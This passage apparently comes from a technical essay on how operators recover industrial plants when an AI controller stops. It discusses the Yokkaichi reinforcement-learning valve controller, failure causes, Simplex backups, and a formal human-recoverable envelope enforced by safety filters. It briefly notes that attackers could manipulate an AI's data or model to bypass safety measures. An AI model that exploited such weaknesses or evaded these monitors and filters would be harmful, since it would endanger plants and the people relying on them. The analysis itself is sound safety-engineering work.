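These scores show the direction of the effect but not its size. An experiment in which automation always delayed people by 5 seconds would get the same score as one in which it always delayed them by 10 minutes. Premise 3 depends on how long the delay is, because a 5-second delay would make no difference in the cooling plant and a 10-minute delay would use up all the time available.

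In a paper on automated cars, Schwarz cites data showing that drivers who take over from highly automated driving may need about 15 seconds to get the car back under control, and as many as 40 before it is fully steady. Control-room operators would probably take much longer, since a driver can see the road and has only a few controls. The gap between the two figures also matters for plants, because an engineer who measures only the time to the operator's first correct action may get a figure much shorter than the time the plant takes to become steady.

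### The test with licensed nuclear crews

Most of these experiments used students or simple simulators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief valves under four conditions, from manual operation to a high degree of automation. In each scenario, one valve stuck open.

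According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have had a lower workload but handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither difference, and crews with more automation were more aware of the situation. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test. Their most important objection for takeover is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a plant fault, but they might still struggle if they lost the software. The stuck valve also stopped the automation from going on to the next step, so the crews had to act, which weakens the objection. But they didn't have to do without the system altogether.

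Wickens and colleagues also questioned the result on awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various measurements had been, but an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. When Jamieson and Skraaning asked them directly, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. These reports may reflect a dislike of new software, but they come from the people who would have to take over.

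Only eight crews took part. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference across crews. If the delay from automation had a standard deviation of 2 minutes across crews, the experiment could easily miss an average delay of less than 2.3 minutes. In the cooling plant, 2.3 minutes is more than a quarter of the time available.

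In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their sceptical conclusion with data from two more scenarios, which they added to make the test more sensitive. They again found no significant effect on response time or performance, which makes a large effect less likely in that control room. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. This matters for the trade-off they propose, but not for whether people can take over.

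Another experiment on nuclear procedures, Tao (2021), had a different result. Highly automated emergency procedures let operators perform well with less mental effort, but reduced their awareness of the situation. The results may differ because the researchers measured awareness differently or tested different procedures. Neither experiment supports a general rule that more automation makes experienced crews slower to recover.

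Better displays may shorten the time an operator needs to take over, though perhaps not for every kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show what the automation is doing. The displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but the same benefits did not appear in a further experiment where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. An AI agent that starts and stops equipment in sequence is closer to the procedural kind, so its owner can't assume that a clear display will make up for lost practice.

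### Plants that change more slowly

Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops and on the cost of a shutdown. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening before they shut it down by hand. In faster failures, they may be able to gain time with a few well-practised actions. When a failure develops in seconds, automatic equipment has to respond. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build the plant if such equipment can't be made reliable and a failure would be unacceptable.

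The pilots of Flight 3272 had seconds, but many plants change more slowly. If the hall in the cooling plant warmed by 0.1 °C a minute instead of 0.5, the operators would have 40 minutes from 28 °C, well over the 15 they need. They could call the engineer who knows the valves and check a plan before acting on it. Being out of practice at manual control would also matter less, because few actions would need exact timing. The operators would still need to know the plant, since a slow mistake can do as much harm as a fast one.

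In a slow plant, each correction takes a while to show its effect, so an out-of-practice operator may make a second one before the first has worked, and set off the swings that Bainbridge described. Faults can also stay hidden for longer. If the reactor's cooling system lost 1 per cent of its capacity a day instead of a minute, the controller could hide the clogging for 40 days, and the valve would hardly move during any one shift. Operators who took over on day 39 would find the temperature on target and the valve 98 per cent open.

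### Operators who work with AI

Grid, rail and air traffic organisations are now planning closer cooperation between operators and AI. Mussi and colleagues include staff from several of these organisations, such as the grid operators RTE and TenneT and the railways Deutsche Bahn and SBB. They describe an AI assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded power lines and learn from the operators' feedback. On the railways, AI could reschedule trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities, or work out a new schedule with the dispatcher.

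In air traffic control, supervisors now decide by themselves when to split or merge sectors of airspace. An AI could predict when this will be necessary and either recommend a plan or carry it out. Mussi and colleagues argue that such systems must preserve human skills. They favour designs in which people and AI learn from each other, but acknowledge that real examples are rare. Their paper sets out needs and plans, and doesn't measure how well operators cope when the AI stops. Koster's observations at TenneT, where operators compared an AI tool's advice with their own judgement, didn't measure this either.

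None of the experiments described above had operators take over a plant that an AI had optimised. The software in the life-support experiments diagnosed and repaired faults, and the nuclear crews' system worked through procedures, but neither searched for a cheaper way to run the plant. The experiments therefore show what people lose when they stop doing a task themselves, but they don't include the thinner margins and unfamiliar configurations that an optimiser might create.

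Researchers could measure that extra time by putting the same crews through the same loss of AI control twice, once from a familiar base state and once from the state the optimiser chose. They would time each recovery until the plant was steady, and vary the order so that practice didn't favour either state. In the cooling-plant example, the times are 10 and 15 minutes, but those figures are made up, and no experiment yet shows how large the difference would be in a real control room.

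## What takes control when the AI stops

Slow or out-of-practice operators matter only if AI control ends abruptly (premise 4) and nothing else can bring the plant to an acceptable state (premise 5). A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where AI has directly controlled two valves since 2022, is a useful test of both premises.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column's liquid level has to stay steady to keep the product pure, and the column should run on waste heat as much as possible because steam is expensive. Rain, snow and sudden temperature changes make both harder. Conventional automation and MPC ran much of the plant but had never successfully controlled two of the column's valves. Operators adjusted these by hand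 about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

In 2020 the equipment maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, began developing an AI controller for the valves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The controller was trained on a simulator, and engineers checked its outputs against past and live data. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. It then controlled both valves by itself from January 17th to February 21st 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran for all 840 hours and that the products met their standards.

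JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the test continued for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the column had used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials would adopt the system permanently. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years without any problems related to the model. These results all come from Yokogawa, the supplier, and its customer ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article.

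The companies kept the other layers of control in place. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks, which block unsafe actions, still work without it. A document from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) describes interlocks and alarms that were independent of the AI even when it only advised operators. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

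In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that if something goes wrong they can stop the AI and go back to the normal control system. But that system could never control the two valves, so operators at Yokkaichi would presumably have to adjust them by hand again. In 2022 they would probably have coped well, since they had done the job for years and had about 15 minutes between adjustments. It is harder to tell how they would do after four years with little practice. The 840 hours without a manual takeover are good evidence that the AI is reliable, but they can't show how well operators would handle one.

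The staff also say that the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways no person would think of. During the 35-day test, several nervous operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. The operators at Yokkaichi had time for a phone call, but in the cooling plant a two-minute call would use up a quarter of the time available.

### How AI control ends

A program or its computer can crash without warning, as in the cooling plant, and the connection between an AI and the plant it controls can fail just as suddenly. In an interview for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said that the company trains its AI off site, then installs it as a small application that only needs a link to the plant's control system. An internet outage shouldn't stop such an application, but a fault in that link would.

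Other failures develop slowly. CISA and its partner agencies warn that an AI model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, for example after the owner changes the production process. An owner who tracks the model's accuracy may have weeks to prepare. Yokogawa reported that the same model remained usable after modifications to the Yokkaichi plant, although its later account also mentions a new version that started in April 2022.

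A cyberattack on an AI can be worse than a crash. The agencies warn that attackers could manipulate an AI's data, model or software to bypass safety measures. The attackers could then put the plant in a dangerous state before anyone cut the AI off, and operators could not trust the AI to return it to a safe one.

Suppliers can also withdraw an AI. Yokogawa (2023) launched an AI service for small on-site controllers, and customers need a licence to run its control models. A licence usually ends on a date both sides know, but a supplier may shut down a remote service with much less notice.

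| Cause | Usual warning | Can the AI return the plant to a base state first? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of the program or computer | None | No |
| Lost connection to the plant | None | No |
| Sudden sensor failure | Little or none | Only if it can manage without the sensor |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | Days to months, if someone checks | Usually |
| Cyberattack | Often none | Operators can't rely on it |
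| Withdrawal by the supplier | Depends on the contract | Yes, with enough notice |
| Deliberate switch-off | Operators choose the moment | Yes, unless they no longer trust it |

Premise 4 is therefore true of several common causes. The record at Yokkaichi is too short to show how often they occur. If abrupt losses happened at random, on average once every 16 months, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent, so even a perfect four-year record would barely rule out that rate. The published record also covers only problems with the model, so it may leave out computer crashes and lost connections.

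### Holding the last setpoints

When an AI optimiser stops, the conventional controllers below it normally hold the last setpoints they received, so the plant stays in the state the optimiser chose, with the same thin margin. This works only if those setpoints are sensible. The plant also needs a timer that raises an alarm when the optimiser's messages stop, because operators may otherwise think the optimiser has no changes to make.

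An AI that controls valves directly, as at Yokkaichi, may leave the plant with less protection when it stops. Suppose a tank contains 500 litres and its limit is 800, with 100 litres a minute flowing in and out. The inflow then rises by 5 per cent. A conventional controller with a level setpoint would open the outlet valve further, and the level would barely change. If the AI has stopped with the outlet valve in a fixed position and nothing else controls the valve, the tank gains about 5 litres a minute and reaches its limit in an hour.

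A conventional controller can take over the valve, but the valve may jump if that controller calculates a different opening. Near a limit, the jump alone could shut down the plant. Engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*, which makes the new controller start from the old one's output. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer*, the standby controller continually tracks the active one's output, so the two outputs match when control switches.

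McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer*, gives a formula for a simple controller. Its output is *Ke* + *b*, where *e* is the error, or distance from the setpoint, *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error, and *b* is an adjustable bias. If the valve is at position *m* at the moment of the switch, the controller sets

*b* = *m* − *Ke*

Suppose the AI left a cooling valve 70 per cent open, the temperature is 4 degrees above the new controller's setpoint, and *K* is 5 percentage points per degree. The bias is then 70 − (5 × 4) = 50, so the controller starts with the valve at 70 per cent. With an old bias of 40, it would have moved the valve to 60 per cent at once and reduced the cooling of a plant that was already too warm.

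Bumpless transfer doesn't restore any margin, because the switch itself doesn't change the temperature. The setpoint determines what happens next. An engineer who asked McMillan about bumpless transfer had found that 99 per cent of the time, people at his plants used the term for a switch in which the controller adopts the current measurement as its setpoint. In the cooling plant, the controller would then try to keep the hall at 28 °C. It could instead keep the old setpoint of 22 °C and lower the temperature gradually, which would restore the margin if the plant had enough cooling. But two chillers can't even hold the hall at 28 °C on a hot afternoon.

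The switch is also harder during a disturbance. The guidelines for bumpless transfer in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) assume that the plant is steady and at its setpoint, although engineers can extend them to changing conditions. If the AI was faulty or under attack, a smooth switch also starts the new controller from a bad output.

### Retreating to a base state

A plant can regain its margin automatically by returning to a base state. If the AI has enough warning, it can do this itself before handing over. In the cooling plant, it would start the two idle chillers, cool the hall to 22 °C and then stop.

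If the AI crashes, a separate fixed-rule program could start the chillers. Suppose it detects within 30 seconds that the AI's messages have stopped, and the extra cooling takes effect 5 minutes later. The hall would warm by 2.75 °C to a peak of 30.75 °C, so the servers would stay on without anyone touching the controls. Google's data-centre cooling system also has an automatic failover to conventional rules.

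The program that takes over when the AI stops needs reliable measurements, working equipment and a list of machines it must not start, such as a chiller with an overheating bearing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes backups that keep recalculating a safe path from the current state, so that the system can revert to the latest path at any time. If the owner stores that path on a separate computer, it will still be available after the AI crashes.

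On a power grid, the order of the steps matters too. If the AI has made five switching changes, operators or software can undo them in 120 different orders, each of which passes through four configurations on the way. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) proposes a measure of how bumpy such a route is, which compares the path of the grid's steady values with the shortest one and also counts the brief swings after each switch. A retreat that ends in a safe configuration could still overload a line on the way, and the base state may itself be overloaded.

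### Protection trips and people

If the plant reaches a limit, the protection system trips it. This is safe only if the trip settings are correct and the plant can reach a safe state by itself. A trip usually leaves the equipment intact but stops production or service, as when the servers shut down at 32 °C.

People are last in line to take control. In the first minutes, they need time and skill that they may not have (premise 3). If automatic equipment has already made the plant safe, they have more time, but they still have to find out what went wrong, decide whether to restart, and run the plant until the AI is available again. They may have to restart it in a base state that newer staff have never operated.

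### The case against relying on people

The most serious objection to the argument is that a person doesn't have to take over when the AI stops. If automatic equipment can keep the plant safe, it doesn't matter that people are too slow. On this view, an owner who expects out-of-practice operators to rescue a plant within minutes has chosen the wrong fallback. The pilots of the X-29 could not have balanced it by hand for long, but they had backup computers. Bainbridge also left the fastest failures to automatic equipment.

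Control engineers have developed this idea into a design called Simplex. An advanced controller, which may be an AI, runs the system while a monitor checks its state. If the system is about to become unsafe, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified to be safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this backup doesn't have to do everything the AI does. It could run a plant at a much higher cost, as long as it keeps the plant safe.

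*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it is within all the limits, and as recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system within those limits from then on. In the cooling plant, any temperature below 32 °C is admissible. If a backup needs 5 minutes to add cooling and the hall warms by at most half a degree a minute, only temperatures below 29.5 °C are recoverable. A monitor that checks once a minute has to switch to the backup at 29 °C, because the hall can warm by half a degree between checks.

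The AI's setpoint of 28 °C is safe with this backup. The operators need 15 minutes in the same two-chiller configuration, and the hall warms by 7.5 °C in that time, so they could only recover if the hall started below 24.5 °C. An automatic backup would therefore let the company keep savings that it would lose by relying on people.

However, the backup has to start from whatever state the AI leaves. If the AI had been running the hall at 30 °C, the servers would shut down after 4 minutes, a minute before the backup's cooling took effect. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that the states from which a backup can recover limit how freely the main controller can operate. They widen those limits by choosing among several backups according to the situation. Their design kept the system safe when they deliberately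 introduced faults, but it was for path-following mobile robots. A power grid can't just stop, as a robot often can, because it has to keep supplying its customers.

Engineers may also have tuned the backup for conditions other than those in which the AI runs the plant. Suppose each correction normally removes 60 per cent of the error, so an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.4 and then 0.16. If a valve movement has *g* times its usual effect in the AI's operating conditions, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − 0.6*g*. When *g* is 4, an error of 1 degree becomes −1.4 and then 1.96, so the backup itself makes the plant unstable.

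Even a well-tuned backup may be less precise than the AI and so need more back-off. In Yokogawa's test on an experimental furnace, the AI overshot the target temperature less than a conventional controller did, and settled there in about 10 minutes rather than about 30.

A conventional backup is least likely to exist where AI is most useful. ENEOS Materials chose its valves because conventional automation and MPC could not control them, and Sakura recommends that others choose similar jobs. A backup for those valves would have to keep the column safe, perhaps by cutting the feed, but it wouldn't have to save steam.

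Larger systems will need more testing. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several of Yokogawa's AI agents jointly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results show that the unit uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas. Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. But one agent could fail while the others keep running, and with four agents, engineers would have to consider 15 combinations of failures.

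### Damage and outages

A trip that keeps one site safe can also cut off supply to many others. The Iberian blackout spread because each generator that tripped raised the voltage for the rest. Spain and Portugal lost all their load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that people considered this very fast for an outage of that size.

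AI could cause simultaneous trips if many plants use the same software. Suppose six power stations of 200 megawatts each run the same optimiser, and a faulty update stops it at all of them. If every station trips safely, no equipment is damaged, but the grid loses 1,200 megawatts at once. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one station, but not the loss of all six.

Automatic protection therefore works much better against damage than against outages. It can prevent damage at most plants that have a safe state to shut down to, however slow the operators are. But if shutting down is the only safe option, there will still be an outage, which will last until people can restart the plant.

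How much a shutdown matters depends on what the plant supplies. If a plant lost its AI 0.75 times a year and each loss led to an 8-hour shutdown, it would be out of service for 6 hours a year on average, or 0.07 per cent of the time. A rubber factory could probably accept that, but a hospital would need another source of power during each shutdown.

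## The human-recoverable envelope: definition and enforcement

Some plants have no automatic backup, and at others a shutdown would do harm. If people are the fallback, the owner can confine the AI to the human-recoverable envelope, the set of states from which people can recover the plant. A computer can enforce the envelope only if engineers define it exactly, including how slowly operators may respond and what they can see.

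### A formal definition

Suppose the AI stops when the plant is in state *x*, which covers the positions of valves and switches as well as temperatures, pressures and levels. The definition needs six ingredients:

- *C* is the set of states within all the operating limits.
- *B* is the set of base states, which operators can hold without the AI.
- *W* is the set of disturbances the owner plans for, such as a heatwave or a pump trip.
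- *P* is the set of procedures the operators can carry out, given how late they start and how fast they can act.
- *I*(*x*) is the set of states that look the same as *x* on the displays, including *x* itself.
- *T* is the deadline for reaching a base state.

State *x* is in the envelope if *P* contains a procedure *p* such that, for every *z* in *I*(*x*) and every *w* in *W*,

*φ*(*t*; *z*, *p*, *w*) ∈ *C* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*; *z*, *p*, *w*) ∈ *B*

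Here *φ* is the plant's state *t* minutes after the AI stops, if the plant was in state *z* when it stopped. In words, the operators have at least one procedure that keeps the plant within its limits and gets it to a base state in time, whichever planned-for disturbance occurs. Until they act, whatever conventional automation is still running controls the plant.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar set for automatic backups, containing the states from which the backup keeps a system within its limits and brings it to a chosen safe set after a fixed time. That definition is simpler because an automatic backup follows one known rule and responds at once to the exact state, whereas people start late and see only what their displays show.

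The displays matter most when two states look alike but need opposite actions. For example, the cooling plant's operators should start the idle chillers if the AI shut them down only to save money, but not if it did so because a bearing was overheating. No single procedure works for both states, so both can fall outside the envelope, even if operators could handle either one once they had identified it. Displaying the AI's reason for the shutdown could bring both states back inside the envelope.

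*P* should contain only procedures that the crew has practised, because a sequence of valve movements that would work is no help if nobody would think of it in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes this approach in its 2007 guidance on manual actions by operators after a fire. The NRC expects written procedures, training, enough staff, working instruments and regular demonstrations that crews can still perform the actions.

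### A tank that fills after the AI stops

Suppose a tank overflows when its level passes 100, and the level rises by half a point a minute once the AI has stopped. If operators need 20 minutes to stop the rise, the tank gains 10 points first, so they can recover from 90 or below. If they need 35 minutes, it gains 17.5 points, and the highest level they can recover from is 82.5. For a level *L*, a rise of *r* points a minute and *N* minutes of time needed, the condition is

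*L* + *rN* ≤ 100

The rate of rise depends on how the AI left the valves. If the AI crashes while filling the tank at 2 points a minute and the inlet valve stays open, operators who need 35 minutes can recover only from a level of 30 or below. If it has throttled the supply so that the level can't rise faster than 0.2 points a minute, they can recover from 93. The envelope can therefore allow a higher level when the AI restricts the inflow.

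This arithmetic assumes that the level stops rising the moment the operators act. If they need 10 more minutes to close a large valve gradually, the level rises another 2.5 points and the limit drops from 82.5 to 80. If they can't drain the tank as fast as it fills, no level is recoverable, and a larger margin only delays the overflow.

The deadline can be the stricter condition. Suppose the base state is a level of 60, and operators can lower the level by half a point a minute once they have control. Starting from 82.5, they need 35 minutes to stop the rise, by which time the level is 100, and another 80 minutes to bring it down to 60, or 115 minutes in total. If another unit starts emptying into the tank after 90 minutes, they must be back at 60 by then, so the highest level they can start from is 70.

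### Typical and slow crews

The limit of 90 is misleading if 20 minutes is the median response time, because the slower half of crews would let a tank at 90 overflow. The air traffic control panel warned of this problem with medians in 1998. The table assumes that the AI keeps the tank at the limit and stops abruptly twice a year. It also assumes that one crew in twenty takes longer than 35 minutes, and that response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

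| Owner plans for | Time needed | Highest level | Expected overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median crew | 20 minutes | 90 | One a year |
| All but the slowest 1 in 20 | 35 minutes | 82.5 | One in 10 years |
| All but the slowest 1 in 100 | 44 minutes | 78 | One in 50 years |

Lowering the limit from 90 to 82.5 gives up 7.5 points of storage and prevents nine in ten overflows. Lowering it another 4.5 points, to 78, prevents four-fifths of the rest. The last row is the least certain because it depends on how often takeovers take unusually long, and an owner is unlikely to have timed enough of them to know.

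Research on cars suggests that such tails exist. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation. Takeover times typically had a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average is too short for slower drivers. In one collection of studies they cite, the average was 2.7 seconds, but the slowest study's average was almost 20. Results from real cars and simulators can also differ substantially. Control-room crews take minutes and work as teams, so the long tail might apply to them, but the specific times would not.

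The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that operators can diagnose the problem and act within the time available. To be reliable, it also needs extra time for what a demonstration may miss, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or a slower crew. If the tank's limit were set at 90 because one crew recovered control in 20 minutes, the test would show only that recovery is feasible. When operators have tens of minutes at most and the task is complicated, the NRC expects a much more rigorous analysis and accepts that its yes-or-no criteria may not be enough.

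Engineers can calculate the time operators have to act more easily than the time they need. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) used a computer model of a nuclear plant to estimate how long operators have to prevent core damage. According to GlobalSpec, the American nuclear industry also has a standard for deciding, based on time, whether operators may perform a safety action or automatic equipment must. An AI optimiser complicates such rules because each change it makes to the setpoints changes the time operators have.

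### What the envelope is not

The envelope is smaller than the safe operating range, because a tank at 93 is within its limit but too full for a slow crew to recover. It also differs from the states the AI could recover from and the states operators have seen before. Suppose the AI needs one minute to stop the rise, the owner plans for 35 minutes, and operators have run the tank by hand at levels from 60 to 95.

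| Level | Within the limit | AI could recover | Operators have seen it | In the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 99.8 | Yes | No | No | No |

Operators may have seen a reading of 93 many times while controlling the tank themselves, but taking over at 93 without warning is a different task. For the same reason, a cap on topological deviation keeps a grid close to its default configuration but doesn't guarantee that operators could recover it.

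The human-recoverable envelope can include states that the AI can't recover from, because people can sometimes do things the AI can't, such as turn a valve that has no motor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, notes that people can supply capabilities or information that automatic recovery lacks.

### Staying inside at every step

If the AI can stop without warning, operators must take over the plant in whatever state it is in. The AI therefore has to keep the plant inside the envelope at all times, because the AI could crash during any minute the plant spends outside it.

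An owner might prefer to let the AI leave the envelope when that is profitable, as long as it returns before handing over. Suppose it holds the tank at 95 for three hours a day and can lower the level by half a point a minute. With 25 minutes' notice it can get back to 82.5, so it can return in time for planned maintenance. But if it crashes at a random moment, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that the tank is at 95, where the operators have 10 minutes, half of what a typical crew needs. With two crashes a year, this would happen about once every four years, or more often if the AI tended to crash in the busy periods when it is filling the tank.

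If the AI crashes, it cannot return the system to the human-recoverable envelope before people take over. It can still do so in a planned takeover, and returning first is good practice in other fields. For example, the control software in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) brings a robot to a safe state before switching it to manual control.

A related method, the filter in *Filtering for Liveness* (2026), guarantees that a system keeps returning to a chosen set of states, each time within a fixed period. An owner could use such a filter to bring a plant to its base state every week, so that operators keep practising there. It would help after a crash only if the filter and its backup controller ran independently of the AI.

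As with the cooling plant's automatic backup, the limit must also allow for what can happen between checks. If a monitor reads the tank's level once a minute, the AI has to keep the level at or below 82 rather than 82.5.

### Simplex with a human fallback

In the Simplex design, a simpler, trusted controller takes over from the AI. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

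The region from which the trusted controller can recover is often an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, as in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). For a reactor whose temperature is *a* degrees from target and whose pressure is *b* bar from target, the region might be

(*a*/4)² + (*b*/2)² < 1

A state 3 degrees and 1 bar from target scores 0.81 and is inside the envelope. At 3 degrees and 1.5 bar, the score rises to 1.13 and the state is outside. Separate limits on temperature and pressure would wrongly accept the second state, because the trusted controller could handle either deviation by itself.

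A person can't replace the trusted controller in this design. If the monitor handed the tank to operators only when the AI was about to exceed 82.5, they would start at the edge of the envelope, and every harmless attempt by the AI to cross it would cause an emergency takeover. It makes more sense to set the boundary by what people can recover from and have an automatic controller enforce it while the AI is running. That controller can be very simple. For the tank, it may only need to close the inlet valve when the AI tries to fill it too far. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise holds that such a system needs a backup and a rule for when to switch to it, not just an alarm.

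Large plants have too many controllers for engineers to check every combination. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others keep their own guarantees, so engineers can work out the switching rules one component at a time. For example, the unit that feeds the tank might guarantee never to raise the level by more than half a point a minute. The limit of 82.5 would then hold only while the unit kept that guarantee.

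### Calculating the envelope backwards

Reachability analysis calculates the states from which a system can reach a target. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) describes one version, which starts with the set of target states and repeatedly adds every state from which some action is sure to lead into the set in one step, until the set stops growing.

For the tank, the calculation can start at the moment the operators gain control, 35 minutes after the AI stops, and work backwards. They can recover if the level is then at most 100. Five minutes earlier, it must have been at most 97.5, and five minutes before that, at most 95. After seven such steps, the calculation reaches the moment the AI stopped, when the limit is 82.5. The calculation accounts for the operators' delay by including the time since the AI stopped in the state.

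This method gives the largest possible envelope if the model is right, but it takes a lot of computation for big plants. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. The paper also points out that the method needs a model people can trust everywhere in the safe range.

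Engineers can save computing time by calculating a cautious region in advance, but this rules out some recoverable states. Jäger and colleagues prepared part of the calculation for their mobile robots in advance and adapted it to the situation as the robot moved. The extra work took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. A plant whose operators respond in tens of minutes would have time for far longer calculations, so computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle there.

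### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function measures how far inside the envelope the plant is. It is positive inside and zero at the edge. For the tank, with its limit of 82, it could be *h* = 82 − *L*. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a simple rule for moving from one step to the next:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *λ*) *h*(now), with *λ* between 0 and 1

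If *λ* is 0.2, the AI may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step. At a level of 77, *h* is 5 and must be at least 4 after the next step, so the level may rise to 78. The following two steps allow 78.8 and 79.44. The steps keep shrinking, so the level approaches 82 without passing it.

A *safety filter* sits between the AI and the plant and applies such a rule to each command. If the AI commands a level of 80 when the rule allows at most 78, the filter sends 78 instead. A command for 76 passes through unchanged.

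The rule works only if some command can always satisfy it. If a storm pushes 3 points of water into the tank in one step and the outlet can remove only 1, no valve position keeps the level below 78. As Kim and colleagues explain, limiting where a system may be doesn't guarantee that it has a way to stay there. They therefore compare filters that start from a known backup, and check whether it could still rescue the system:

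- A *backup control barrier function* finds the command closest to the AI's that keeps the system recoverable.
- *Model predictive shielding* accepts the AI's command if the backup could recover the system one step later, and otherwise uses the backup.
- *Gatekeeper* looks for the longest time the AI can continue before the backup has to take over.

A filter for abrupt takeovers has to check that people could recover from every state along the AI's planned path, not just the last one. Suppose the AI plans to fill the tank to 95 and drain it to 80 within an hour, and the backup is a crew that needs 35 minutes. Gatekeeper could approve the whole plan because the crew can take over safely at the end, but if the AI crashes at 95, the tank overflows. Model predictive shielding interferes with the AI more than gatekeeper does. Kim and colleagues count gatekeeper's lighter interference as an advantage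 and criticise backup-based filters for sometimes overruling an AI whose own plan was safe, but an owner needs that caution if the AI may crash.

Berrueta and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the system in a region from which a trusted recovery controller can take over at any time. They prove that, once this controller takes over, the system's distance from the planned recovery path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*γt*). If *γ* is 0.1 per minute, no more than 14 per cent of the distance is left after 20 minutes. The proof requires a good model of the recovery controller but no model of the AI, so it holds however aggressive or poorly understood the AI is. They tested the method on a full-size driverless racing car in the rain, and the method repeatedly recovered the car from driving at the limits of its grip.

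### When the backup is a person

For an operator, Berrueta and colleagues' approach would require a model of how people recover a plant, and no exact model exists. Without one, the guarantee is no longer that the plant will stay within its limits, but that at least 95 per cent of crews will keep it there if they behave as they did in the drills.

Some variants of Simplex already allow for delay. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes Net-Simplex, which shrinks its recovery region to allow for a bounded network delay. Engineers could treat operators as a very slow network, but they couldn't guarantee a maximum delay as they can for a network, because a crew might misread the situation and never find the right action.

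A statistical bound can replace the missing maximum takeover time. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds such a bound to a barrier function for robots that move around people, to allow for errors in predicting what they will do. A simple version for takeovers would use the longest time from 19 drills. If the next takeover resembles the drills, it has a one in 20 chance of being slower than all of them. But a real failure may not resemble a drill that the crew knew was coming, and the crew's skills may have faded since.

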